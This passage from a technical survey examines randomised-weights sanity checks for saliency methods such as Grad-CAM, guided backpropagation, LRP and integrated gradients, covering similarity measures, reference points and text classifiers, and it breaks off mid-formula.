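The results are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), which are almost the same. After many layers, the choice of class affects little more than the overall scale of the map, and normalising the map removes that effect. The variant of LRP that matches gradient times input doesn't have this problem, because it keeps negative as well as positive contributions. The proof does not cover guided backpropagation, whose matrices can contain negative weights.

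Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer one theory for both cases in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that guided backpropagation and the positive variants of LRP remove negative terms at each layer, which brings the map closer to the input. Random weights don't disturb this process as long as they point in all directions equally. To test the theory, they set most of the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. The result of a weights test therefore depends partly on how the tester destroys the weights, since a method can be insensitive to random weights but still produce different maps when weights are set to zero.

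### Why Guided Grad-CAM fails as well

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. Suppose four neighbouring pixels on a cat's fur have guided backpropagation values of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. All four lie within one cell of the coarse Grad-CAM map, where the value is about 0.9. The products are about 0.09, 0.81, 0.18 and 0.72.

If we replace the top layer's weights with random values, the Grad-CAM value might change to 0.3, while guided backpropagation hardly changes. The product becomes 0.03, 0.27, 0.06 and 0.24, the same pattern of stripes at a third of the brightness. The pattern disappears only where the new Grad-CAM value is zero. Elsewhere, a person sees the same fur and edges as before, and measures of local pattern also detect them.

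Grad-CAM itself avoids this problem because it uses the true gradient, including negative values, and stops at the feature maps, before the backward pass can rebuild image details.

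## Reading the result of a randomisation test

A randomisation test produces a similarity score between two sets of maps, but researchers have not agreed on what score counts as a pass. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold. Later studies that ran the randomised-weights test on Grad-CAM with other networks and measures reported scores from about zero to above 0.9.

### Three runs from 2026

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained a MobileNetV2 network to sort photographs of leaves into 38 classes of crop and disease, with a test accuracy of 99.4%. They then randomised its weights step by step, from the final dense layer downwards. The table gives the average rank correlation between the original maps and those from the randomised network for 40 photographs of apple leaves.

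| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| + last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| + blocks 14 to 17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| + blocks 10 to 13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| + blocks 6 to 9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| + blocks 0 to 5 (whole network) | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that Grad-CAM's maps changed substantially and that SmoothGrad partly fails. Both conclusions are reasonable, but neither follows from a rule fixed in advance. A stricter reader could object that a map has not changed enough if it still correlates at 0.39 after the classifier is randomised. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had counted SmoothGrad among the methods whose maps change.

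*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts saliency methods as games between two players, reports scores for full randomisation only, averaged over 565 ImageNet photographs. The HOG measure compares the directions of edges in two maps, and LayerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell of a feature map separately.

| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, rank | ResNet-50, HOG |
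|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | 0.129 | −0.502 | 0.151 |
| LayerCAM | −0.011 | 0.052 | 0.266 | 0.145 |
| Epsilon-LRP | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0 (constant map) | 0 (constant map) |

These are the clearest results in Grad-CAM's favour, since its scores are close to zero on both networks. They do not extend to the related methods Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, which behave quite differently on the ResNet-50. The "full" randomisation was incomplete on the ResNet-50, because its normalisation layers, which rescale each feature map with learned values, kept their trained values. This VGG-16 has no such layers, which may be one reason why the plain gradient scores 0.148 on the ResNet-50 and only 0.013 on VGG-16.

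The third run used a small transformer for medical images. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) compared maps before and after full randomisation on 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. Each map has 196 cells, and the overlap is the share of the brightest 10% of cells that the two maps have in common. Unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.10.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
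|---|---|---|---|
| The model's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

For Grad-CAM, the two maps are nearly identical by cosine similarity but unrelated by rank correlation. They share about four of their 20 brightest cells, where chance would give two. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Angelakis calls integrated gradients the most clearly parameter-sensitive method on all the measures, but its top-10% overlap was higher than Grad-CAM's and about twice that of RISE.

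### Similarity that comes from the measure

The high cosines have a simple explanation. The cosine similarity of two maps $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

and it doesn't subtract the average of each map first. Take the maps (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2) and (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2). Their correlation is exactly zero, but their cosine is 4/4.16, or 0.96, because both consist mostly of the same constant background. In general, two unrelated positive maps whose standard deviation is a fraction $v$ of their average have a cosine of

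$$\frac{1}{1+v^2}$$

This gives 0.96 for $v=0.2$ and 0.92 for $v=0.3$, close to the values Angelakis measured for the built-in map and Grad-CAM respectively. Angelakis likewise warns that cosine alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values.

LIME's HOG scores are a similar case. LIME learns about the network only through its outputs, so its maps can hardly fail to depend on what the network has learned. Its HOG similarity on VGG-16 is nevertheless 0.864, by far the highest in the table apart from that of a related masking method. LIME divides the photograph into segments along its visible edges before it queries the network, so every map has the same outlines, and the high HOG similarity mostly reflects these. LIME's zeros on the ResNet-50 are equally uninformative. There, the randomised network's output no longer depended on which segments were hidden, so every map was constant,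 and the paper scores constant maps as 0 by convention. Under a different convention, they would have counted as missing.

### Many images, few random draws

A single random draw can give almost any correlation, as the example with two feature maps in the previous section showed. Averaging over images often doesn't fix this.

Because MobileNetV2 ends in global average pooling and one dense layer, randomising the classifier changes only the weights that Grad-CAM gives its 1,280 final feature maps. All images explained for the same class share the same weights. The 40 apple photographs come from four classes, ten from each, and the network classifies almost all of them correctly. The 0.39 in the first row of the table is therefore effectively an average of about four independent draws. If the correlation varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of four draws has a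 standard error of 0.25. Reducing this to 0.1 would take 25 draws. Saini and Manikandan do not mention repeating the randomisation.

The ReLU can also raise the average correlation. Before the ReLU, every set of random weights has an equally likely opposite that produces the same map with all signs reversed, so positive and negative correlations cancel over many draws. They no longer cancel after the ReLU. When the random weights make the leaf positive, the map may resemble the trained one, but when they make it negative, the ReLU sets it to zero instead of leaving a reversed map. Fewer negative correlations then remain to offset the positive ones, whether blank maps are counted as zero or excluded.

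An average correlation near zero needs the same care. Grad-CAM's −0.007 on VGG-16 could come from 565 correlations that are all near zero. It could also come from correlations of 0.7 on half the images and −0.7 on the other half, in which case the map would keep its layout and only its sign would depend on the random draw. Both cases give about the same average, so the spread has to be reported too.

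Grad-CAM++ builds its weights from positive gradients only, so even in a random network every feature map enters with a positive weight and the maps can't cancel each other. If total activation in the random network tends to be high where the trained map is dark, the correlation will be consistently negative across images. That would fit the −0.502 on the ResNet-50, although the paper offers no explanation. A score of −0.5 is not a better pass than a score of 0, because it indicates that the randomised map is still systematically related to the trained one.

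### Signs and absolute values

In the original experiments, much of the integrated gradients map seemed to remain after randomisation when the tester ignored the signs of its values. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, objected in a 2018 note. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes cascading randomisation if the test compares signed values but fails if it compares absolute values.

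This also applies to Grad-CAM, even though its maps have no negative values, because its ReLU discards information about sign. A tester can keep that information by comparing the weighted sums before the ReLU. The maps below again come from the two-filter example, with trained weights of 1 and −1 and random weights of −0.5 and 0.8.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, before the ReLU | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
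| Random, before the ReLU | −2 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Trained, after the ReLU | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, after the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The rank correlation is −1 before the ReLU and −0.89 after it, because the zeros are tied. If the tester takes absolute values before the ReLU, the correlation becomes +0.6. The same pair of maps can therefore appear completely reversed or fairly similar, depending on how they are processed. If people will see only the ordinary Grad-CAM map, that is the right one to test. The version without the ReLU better shows whether the underlying calculation has changed, and it avoids most of the problems with ties and blank maps.

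### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues prove that pure noise does as well on SSIM as any map reasonably can. Take a patch at the same position in the maps of the trained and the randomised network, and hold its averages and variances fixed. Suppose also that the expected covariance $v_{AB}$ is not negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

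$$\frac{C_2}{C_2+v_A+v_B}$$

The proof uses only the SSIM formula. The covariance appears once, in the numerator of the factor for contrast and pattern, so the smallest permitted covariance gives the smallest score. The other factor, for brightness, never exceeds 1.

Fresh random numbers have zero covariance with any other map, so a saliency method that ignored both the network and the image and returned new noise each time would pass the test easily. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, on maps scaled from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.0009/0.1809, or 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that noise also passes under two other measures, with a rank correlation of 0 and the largest mean squared difference between normalised maps.

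A low score can come from sensitivity to the weights or from noise in the method, and we can't tell which from the score. Binder and colleagues think this makes gradient methods look better than they are. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies so erratically that it resembles noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. Under their normalisation, unrelated maps with a mean of zero have a mean squared difference of 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to that value.

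The same suspicion applies to fixes that make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* proposes a "competition among labels", which uses the gradients of all class scores, not just the chosen one, to set some pixels in the map to zero. With this change, gradient times input and LRP both pass. The improvement may be genuine, since the competition makes a map more specific to its class. But in a random network, which class wins a pixel is largely a matter of chance, so the competition may also lower the similarity by scattering zeros at random. The paper calls for less disruptive checks than randomising a layer or training on corrupted data.

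Noise from gradient shattering affects Grad-CAM less than it affects the plain gradient. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, the gradient is constant within each feature map. Shattering therefore can't explain Grad-CAM's score of 0.020 on the ResNet-50, although the feature maps of a random network may also be noisy. On SSIM, Grad-CAM has the opposite problem, because its smooth maps can score high even when they are unrelated.

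How the tester scales the maps matters too. The 2018 study divided each map by its largest absolute value, which a single extreme cell can determine. Suppose a map of 7 by 7 cells has one cell at 1 and the rest at 0.5, and randomisation raises only the brightest cell, to 2. Dividing by the maximum lowers all the other cells from 0.5 to 0.25, so most of the map appears to have lost half its brightness. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the root mean square of the map instead:

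$$\tilde a_i=\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_j a_j^2}}$$

In the example, this lowers the other cells by about 10%, from 0.97 to 0.88. Rank correlation is the same under either scaling.

### Strong activations survive on top of a random network

Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful method should sometimes score high. Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so in its early steps the lower layers keep their trained weights and still detect the same things in the image.

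If the trained lower layers do not respond to some part of the image, no layers above them can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map must leave that part dark in both cases. Binder and colleagues illustrate this by randomising the layers above the twelfth in a VGG-16, using five different seeds. In the LRP maps, the surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and the flagstick stayed visible.

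The other part is a theorem about activations of different strength. Take a group of $n_L$ strong activations and a group of $n_S$ weak ones, none of them negative, such that every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. Both feed into a neuron whose weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Given that the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group matches or exceeds it is at most

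$$P=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For a tenfold gap and groups of equal size, this is $0.5-\arctan(10)/\pi$, or about 3.2%. The formula holds because the ratio of two normally distributed totals follows a Cauchy distribution.

A heatmap shows brightness per cell rather than the total for a region, so comparing averages is often more relevant. Binder and colleagues show that for averages, the fraction under the square root is inverted.

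| Gap $K$ | Weak activations per strong one | Probability for totals | Probability for averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 25% | 0.3% |

A large dim background can easily have more total activation than a small active object, but it will rarely look brighter per cell. When Binder and colleagues put activations from three trained ImageNet networks into the formula, the probabilities were mostly low.

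The theorem concerns a single neuron and covers the size of a contribution, not its sign. The strong group's total is as likely to be negative as positive. The sign is crucial for Grad-CAM because its ReLU turns negative values black. With random weights on top of trained feature maps, a strongly active region tends to get either the highest values in the map or the most negative ones. The region stands out in the absolute values before the ReLU, but in the finished map it may be the brightest spot or missing altogether. The theorem also assumes a separate weight for every activation, whereas Grad-CAM applies one weight to a whole feature map. The theorem therefore fits best where strong and weak cells respond to different filters. If two cells respond to the same filters in the same proportions, the more active one always has the larger absolute value.

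In networks with skip connections something survives with certainty. If a layer's output is the sum of a branch with random weights and an unchanged copy of its input, the score is approximately

$$A(x;\theta)+B(x)$$

where only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta$. Any explanation that adds up in the same way will contain the explanation of $B$ before and after. Binder and colleagues suggest leaving such a constant part out of the comparison, along with the areas to which the lower layers don't respond. They concede that this is hard to define in general and would cost the test its universality.

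### The conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues took up these questions because two kinds of test ranked saliency methods differently. One was cascading randomisation of the weights. The other, an occlusion test, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with a blurred copy and measured how far the class's probability fell. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the occlusion test, although guided backpropagation does poorly in the randomised-weights test. They did not include Grad-CAM, so the experiment does not show which of the two tests would favour it.

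How much this result counts against the randomised-weights test depends on what an occlusion test measures. Binder and colleagues admit that partly blurred images are implausible inputs. A method could also do well on this test by finding the object, without showing why the network preferred one class to another. Guided backpropagation marks edges and textures almost regardless of the class, and blurring them will probably lower the network's score for whatever the photograph shows. The occlusion result is good evidence that guided backpropagation finds regions the network needs, but it doesn't address the complaint that its maps barely depend on the upper layers.

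Binder and colleagues agree that changing a network's weights should change its explanations, but they object to grading methods by the size of the change. They would keep the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation has any effect on the maps, and they advise against using it to choose between two methods that both pass. On that reading, the ResNet-50 scores of 0.020 for Grad-CAM and 0.148 for the gradient do not make Grad-CAM the better method.

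### The task can decide the verdict

A randomisation test compares two maps for the same image, and some images leave little room for the maps to differ. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this can distort the result. Binder and colleagues summarise Yona and Greenfeld's experiments as showing that some methods seem to fail because of the task the testers chose, not because the methods ignore the network's weights.

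In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, only the digit can produce any activation. A trained network uses the digit and a random network also responds to it, so even a perfect saliency method would highlight the digit for both, and the maps would look alike because of the task. Suppose instead that every image contains a digit on the left and a letter on the right, and the label depends only on the digit. The trained network should mostly ignore the letter, while a random one would respond to both. A method that reflects the network could then produce different maps for the two networks, so matching maps would be much stronger evidence of a fault in the method.

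The apple leaf photographs resemble the images of lone digits more than the images of pairs. They show a single leaf in a similar position on a uniform background, and in Saini and Manikandan's sample the leaf fills 60% of the frame on average. Even random filters respond differently to a textured leaf and a plain background. This could explain why Grad-CAM retained a correlation of 0.18 when the whole network was random, compared with 0.02 and −0.007 on the more varied ImageNet photographs. The networks and the random weights also differed, so the comparison only suggests that the task contributed.

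A fair test of Grad-CAM would include images with at least two objects, only one of which belongs to the class being explained. With these images, the tester can also check directly that the trained model's map changes when it is computed for another object's class.

### Two repaired versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) try to fix some of these faults while keeping the idea of the test. They propose a smooth version and an efficient version of the test, whose formal name they shorten to MPRT.

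Smooth MPRT deals with noise. The tester makes $N$ copies of the image $x$, adds a little random noise $\eta_i$ to each, and averages the maps before comparing them:

$$q_{\text{smooth}}=\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Phi(x+\eta_i,f),\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Phi(x+\eta_i,\hat f_l)\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the saliency method, $f$ the trained network, $\hat f_l$ the network randomised as far as layer $l$, and $\rho$ a similarity measure such as SSIM. Noise that differs between copies averages out, so the result should be closer to the part of the map that the image and the network determine. The results stabilised at about $N=50$, which makes the test take 50 times as much computation.

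On ImageNet, with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the SSIM scores of gradient methods rose strongly under this version, so part of their earlier success was due to noise. The scores of guided backpropagation and a variant of LRP hardly changed. The gap between the best and worst of seven methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods. The smoothing also tends to erase the difference between a method and its own smoothed version, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad.

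Efficient MPRT does without similarity measures. It compares how complex the maps are before and after full randomisation:

$$q_{\text{efficient}}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i$$

The tester sorts the values of a map into $B$ bins, and $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. $\xi$ is the entropy of this histogram, which is low if most values fall into one bin and high if they spread evenly. A random network's output is less certain, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to produce a map with higher entropy for it, with $q$ above zero.

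Suppose a map has eight cells and the histogram has four bins. In the trained map, six cells fall into the lowest bin and two other bins hold one cell each, which gives an entropy of 0.74. In the random map, each bin holds two cells, which gives an entropy of 1.39. The result is the relative increase in entropy, $(1.39-0.74)/0.74$, or about 0.88.

A histogram doesn't record positions, which is a serious weakness for Grad-CAM. If randomisation moves the highlight from the dog to the sky without changing its shape or brightness, the two histograms are identical and $q$ is 0, as if nothing had changed. If the random weights make the map blank, all its values fall into one bin and the entropy is 0. Then $q$ is −1, the worst possible score, even though the map has lost everything it showed.

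Hedström and colleagues ranked ten methods, including Grad-CAM, with the original and efficient versions of the test, on ImageNet and two sets of small greyscale images. They added random attributions as a control, which should rank last. Random attributions ranked lower under the efficient version than under the original, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and epsilon-LRP ranked lower still, by small margins. This is weak evidence against Grad-CAM, given how the score treats blank maps and highlights that move. No method was consistently best, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient methods.

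Hedström and colleagues also tested the tests. A reliable test should give much the same result after a slight disturbance of the images or weights and a different one after a severe disturbance. They combined several measures of this into a score from 0 to 1. Eight of their comparisons used a group of methods that included Grad-CAM:

| Network and images | Group of methods | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
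|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion MNIST | four | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.677 |
| LeNet, Fashion MNIST | five | 0.647 | 0.680 | 0.626 |
| LeNet, MNIST | four | 0.539 | 0.555 | 0.653 |
| LeNet, MNIST | five | 0.597 | 0.623 | 0.618 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | four | 0.673 | 0.678 | 0.646 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | five | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.628 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | four | 0.637 | 0.688 | 0.630 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | five | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.610 |

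The smooth version beat the original in all eight comparisons, though by 0.051 at most and often by less than the variation between runs. The efficient version beat the original in only four, including one of the four on ImageNet. For tests that involve Grad-CAM, the smooth version is the safer improvement.

Hedström and colleagues add that every method they tested changed to some degree when they randomised the network, so every method, including guided backpropagation, passes a yes-or-no check on the fully random network. Using the score to grade methods instead doesn't solve this, because the score is biased.

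Asking the yes-or-no question at each step of the cascade solves this problem, because guided backpropagation fails at the first steps and not at the last. For the same reason, reversing the order of randomisation cannot replace the original order. Hedström and colleagues prefer to start at the input, because this destroys the strong activations that would otherwise survive. But guided backpropagation depends mainly on the early layers, so it would immediately pass a test that starts there. Starting at the output tests whether the map depends on the decision, while starting at the input tests whether it depends on the detected patterns.

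### Finding reference points

A score of 0.39 is easier to interpret if one knows what scores to expect from maps that should agree and from maps that should not. Saini and Manikandan's study provides an upper reference point, though they collected the data for another purpose. They trained further networks on the same leaves by federated learning, in which several parties train a shared network without pooling their images. On 380 test photographs, the Grad-CAM maps of four such networks had an average rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.76 with those of the original network. All of these networks classified about 98% or more of the test photographs correctly. This suggests that the maps of two good networks for the same task correlate at about 0.75 rather than 1.

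Against the baseline of 0.75, Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.39 after the classifier was randomised is a considerable drop, about two thirds of the way to its final 0.18. SmoothGrad looks worse when compared with its own baseline. Its maps for different well-trained networks correlated at only 0.61 to 0.67, but randomising the classifier left a correlation of 0.75, so switching to another good network changed the map more than randomising the classifier did. The contrast with Grad-CAM is striking, although the two comparisons used different numbers of images and the federated networks also differ from the original in their early layers.

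The lower reference point should come from unrelated maps that are as smooth as Grad-CAM's. MobileNetV2 produces a Grad-CAM map of 7 by 7 cells. If the 49 cells of two unrelated maps varied independently, their rank correlation would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{48}$, or about 0.14. Neighbouring cells tend to have similar values, so the true spread is wider. A tester who treated all 50,176 pixels of the enlarged map as independent would calculate 0.0045 and mistake many chance correlations for real ones. To make suitable unrelated maps, a tester can draw random values on the 7 by 7 grid, smooth them to match the Grad-CAM maps and enlarge them in the same way.

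Two independently randomised copies of the same network offer another lower reference point. Neither copy has learned anything, so whatever their maps have in common comes from the image and the network's design. *Playing the Network Backward* applies this idea to the backward pass, the calculation behind a map. It describes the pass as a set of routes from the output to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures the distance between the routes of two networks. The distance is 0 if the routes are identical and 1 if the networks share none. For the routes that underlie the gradient, two random copies were 0.94 to 0.96 apart, because both cut some routes short at inactive neurons. A trained and a randomised network 0.94 apart are therefore as different as two random copies, even though the distance is below 1.

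The distance between calculations also poorly predicted how much the maps changed. Partway through the randomisation, the change in an image's route was at most weakly correlated with the change in its gradient or LRP map (no correlation exceeded 0.19 in size). Some LRP maps stayed recognisable although the calculation behind them had changed completely, and the paper still counts these maps as failures. The experiment did not cover Grad-CAM's own calculation.

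### What to report

A reader can interpret a randomised-weights test of Grad-CAM without a universal pass mark if the tester does the following:

1. Repeat the whole test with at least 20 sets of random weights. Report the average and the spread over these draws, separately from the spread over images.
2. Compare the finished maps and also the signed maps before the ReLU. State how many maps were blank and how they entered the average.
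3. Use two measures that fail in different ways, such as the rank correlation on the coarse grid and the overlap of the brightest 10% of cells. Leave out cosine similarity, and use SSIM only alongside a baseline.
4. Give the same measures for smooth random maps and for a second network trained on the same task, so that each score has a lower and an upper reference point.
5. Randomise once from the output down and once from the input up, and report every step. State which learned values, such as those in normalisation layers, stayed in place.
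6. Include images with two or more objects, and keep the explained class fixed throughout.

If the similarity scores after randomising the output layer are still as high as those between maps from two well-trained networks, the map does not measurably depend on how the output layer weights its inputs.

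## Running the tests on text classifiers

In their 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM only on image classifiers. They describe their tests as applicable to any explanation method, and both tests do work on text, but citing the study in support of Grad-CAM on a text network means extrapolating from images. At least one other method, integrated gradients, gave different results on images and text.

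### Integrated gradients on images and text

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues ran the randomised-weights test on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, trained to label sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative. They randomised each network from the output layer down, with ten random draws per layer. They computed integrated gradients with its usual multiplier (the difference between the input and the baseline) and without it.

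On images, the version without the multiplier looked random from the third step of the cascade. The usual version still showed the outlines of the picture, and its SSIM was about twice as high. On text, both versions changed, and the median cosine similarity to the original explanation was close to zero.

The difference arises because a word enters the network as a vector of hundreds of numbers, while a reader needs one score per word. Kokhlikyan and colleagues therefore add up the scores along the vector. If $e$ is the word's vector minus the baseline and $g$ holds the accumulated gradients, the word's score is

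$$s=\sum_d e_d\,g_d$$

If a word's vector is (1, −1) and the trained gradients are (2, −1), the products are 2 and 1, and the word scores 3. If random weights change the gradients to (1, 1), the products are 1 and −1, and the word scores 0. The products still reflect some of the vector's pattern, but adding them cancels it out. If the random gradients are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma\lVert e\rVert$, where $e$ is the word's vector. The score's distribution therefore depends on the word only through the length of its vector.

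A pixel's score depends on its brightness in the same way. But brightness ranges from zero to the maximum and forms a visible picture, while the lengths of word vectors usually vary much less and don't form one.

Instead of summing the products, some researchers take their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, so positive and negative terms can't cancel. With hundreds of dimensions and random gradients, this norm is close to $\sigma\lVert e\rVert$ in every draw. Words with long vectors then rank high whatever the weights are, and the explanation can look stable for the same reason as an image map with absolute values.

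The contrast between images and text also depends on the measure, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They computed the signed rank correlation for both, and its median was close to zero on images too, with or without the multiplier. The correlations varied more on text, as expected with so few words. For two unrelated rankings of 20 words, the correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or about 0.23. Their averages used at most ten inputs per network.

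They also tried the randomised-labels test on text, and report that the explanations looked quite different after training on shuffled labels. They give no similarity score for this comparison. None of their text experiments included Grad-CAM.

### Other tests on text networks

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, got a less favourable result. They used four transformer encoders on four datasets. Each classifier had a pretrained encoder followed by two dense layers, and the "untrained" version had the same encoder but random dense layers. They compared the top 25% of tokens in two explanations by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared tokens divided by the number in either set. For a text of 20 tokens, two random selections would score about 15%.

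The table shows the averages over the 16 combinations. KernelSHAP drops many combinations of words to estimate each word's average effect on the output.

| Method | Two trained networks | Trained and untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Randomising the dense layers changed the gradient's top tokens no more than retraining them from a different initialisation did. This is probably partly because the encoder, which does most of the processing, stayed the same, and partly because Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm, which discards signs. KernelSHAP's explanations, which depend only on the network's outputs, changed far more.

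Zafar and colleagues also removed tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. On the untrained BERT classifier for SST-2, this meant removing 49% of the tokens in random order, 42% in the gradient's order and 26% in KernelSHAP's. They count it as a failure that the methods beat random order on an untrained network. That seems too strict, because an untrained network also responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words. KernelSHAP found them, and its explanations also changed with the weights, as they should.

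Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, included a model closer to the standard text network, with pretrained word vectors, filters of several widths, max pooling and a single dense layer. For each dataset they trained five copies from different starting weights and left five more with random weights. They then checked, for pairs of copies and text by text, whether a larger difference in the networks' activations went with a larger difference in their explanations. This is more demanding than a randomisation test, because explanations have to change more when the network changes more. No explanation method was best throughout.

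They also showed that combining the vector dimensions differently can change the results substantially. With the convolutional network and a dataset of sentence pairs, guided backpropagation had an overall score of 0.403 when they averaged over the dimensions and 0.875 when they used the L2 norm. The score combines several criteria, including agreement with human annotations, so this difference does not show that the L2 norm is better for a randomisation test.

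Neither study included Grad-CAM, and a literature search up to 2026 found no randomisation test of Grad-CAM on a text classifier. *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* (2020) tested its usefulness on text by reducing a network's input to words that Grad-CAM had scored highly during training. Accuracy stayed about the same, but enough words remained to form coherent sentences, so the filter may have removed little. The experiment did not use random weights.

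### Why some similarity is unavoidable

Grad-CAM-Text may well behave differently from integrated gradients. The argument below follows from its formulas, and no published experiment has tested it.

In the standard text network, the word vectors and filters alone determine which n-gram each filter selects and what its pooled value is. The dense layers come afterwards, so randomising only those layers changes the derivatives of the class score but not the selected n-grams or their pooled values. Because Grad-CAM-Text multiplies each pooled value by its derivative (or by zero if the derivative is negative), it can only reweight the same n-grams. It is correct to leave out the other n-grams, since they have no influence on the decision.

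Take the invented review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" and four filters of two words each. The class is "positive".

| | is superb | acting is | is thin | thin but |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled value | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Trained derivative | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Trained effect | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random derivative, draw A | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Effect, draw A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
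| Random derivative, draw B | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Effect, draw B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Draw A moves "is thin" to the top of the ranking, while draw B leaves "is superb" there. No draw can give a nonzero score to "plot" or to either "the", and these three words tie at zero in every explanation, which raises the rank correlation.

The restriction matters most in long texts. A network with 50 filters for each width of two, three and four words can pick out at most 150 n-grams. These candidates may cover all of a 20-word text, which contains only 54 n-grams of these widths, but they will miss many words in a 200-word text, which contains 594.

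Even if every word is a candidate, words that many filters pick out tend to score higher. Grad-CAM-Text removes negative derivatives before it adds up the effects, so filters can't cancel each other as they can in ordinary Grad-CAM. Suppose 25 filters pick out n-grams with "superb" and four others pick out n-grams with "plot", all with a pooled value of 1. If the random derivatives come from a standard normal distribution, each filter contributes 0.40 on average, so the average score is about 10 for "superb" and 1.6 for "plot". "Superb" scores higher in roughly 99% of draws.

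Some similarity after randomising the dense layers is therefore expected and does not prove that Grad-CAM-Text has failed. Strong activations similarly survive on top of a random image network. But the similarity doesn't count in the method's favour either, because a map that barely changes can't show how the dense layers used the evidence.

Two comparisons help to tell how much the dense layers matter. The first compares the signed filter effects from trained and randomised dense layers, calculated without setting negative derivatives to zero. With a single dense layer and random weights centred on zero, their similarity should average zero, as it does for image maps before the ReLU. The second compares the finished explanations from two independently randomised sets of dense layers. Their overlap measures how much similarity the candidates produce without any training of those layers. If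 the overlap is almost complete, the finished explanation hardly depends on the dense layers.

### Measuring overlap

SSIM and HOG compare images, so they don't apply to a row of words. Cosine similarity suited integrated gradients, whose scores can be positive or negative, but it would exaggerate the similarity of Grad-CAM-Text's word scores, which are never negative. Rank correlation works if the tester reports how many words tie at zero.

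People usually see only the top few items, so the number of words that two top-3 lists share is a useful main measure. If both lists are random selections from a text of $n$ words, they share on average

$$\frac{3\times3}{n}$$

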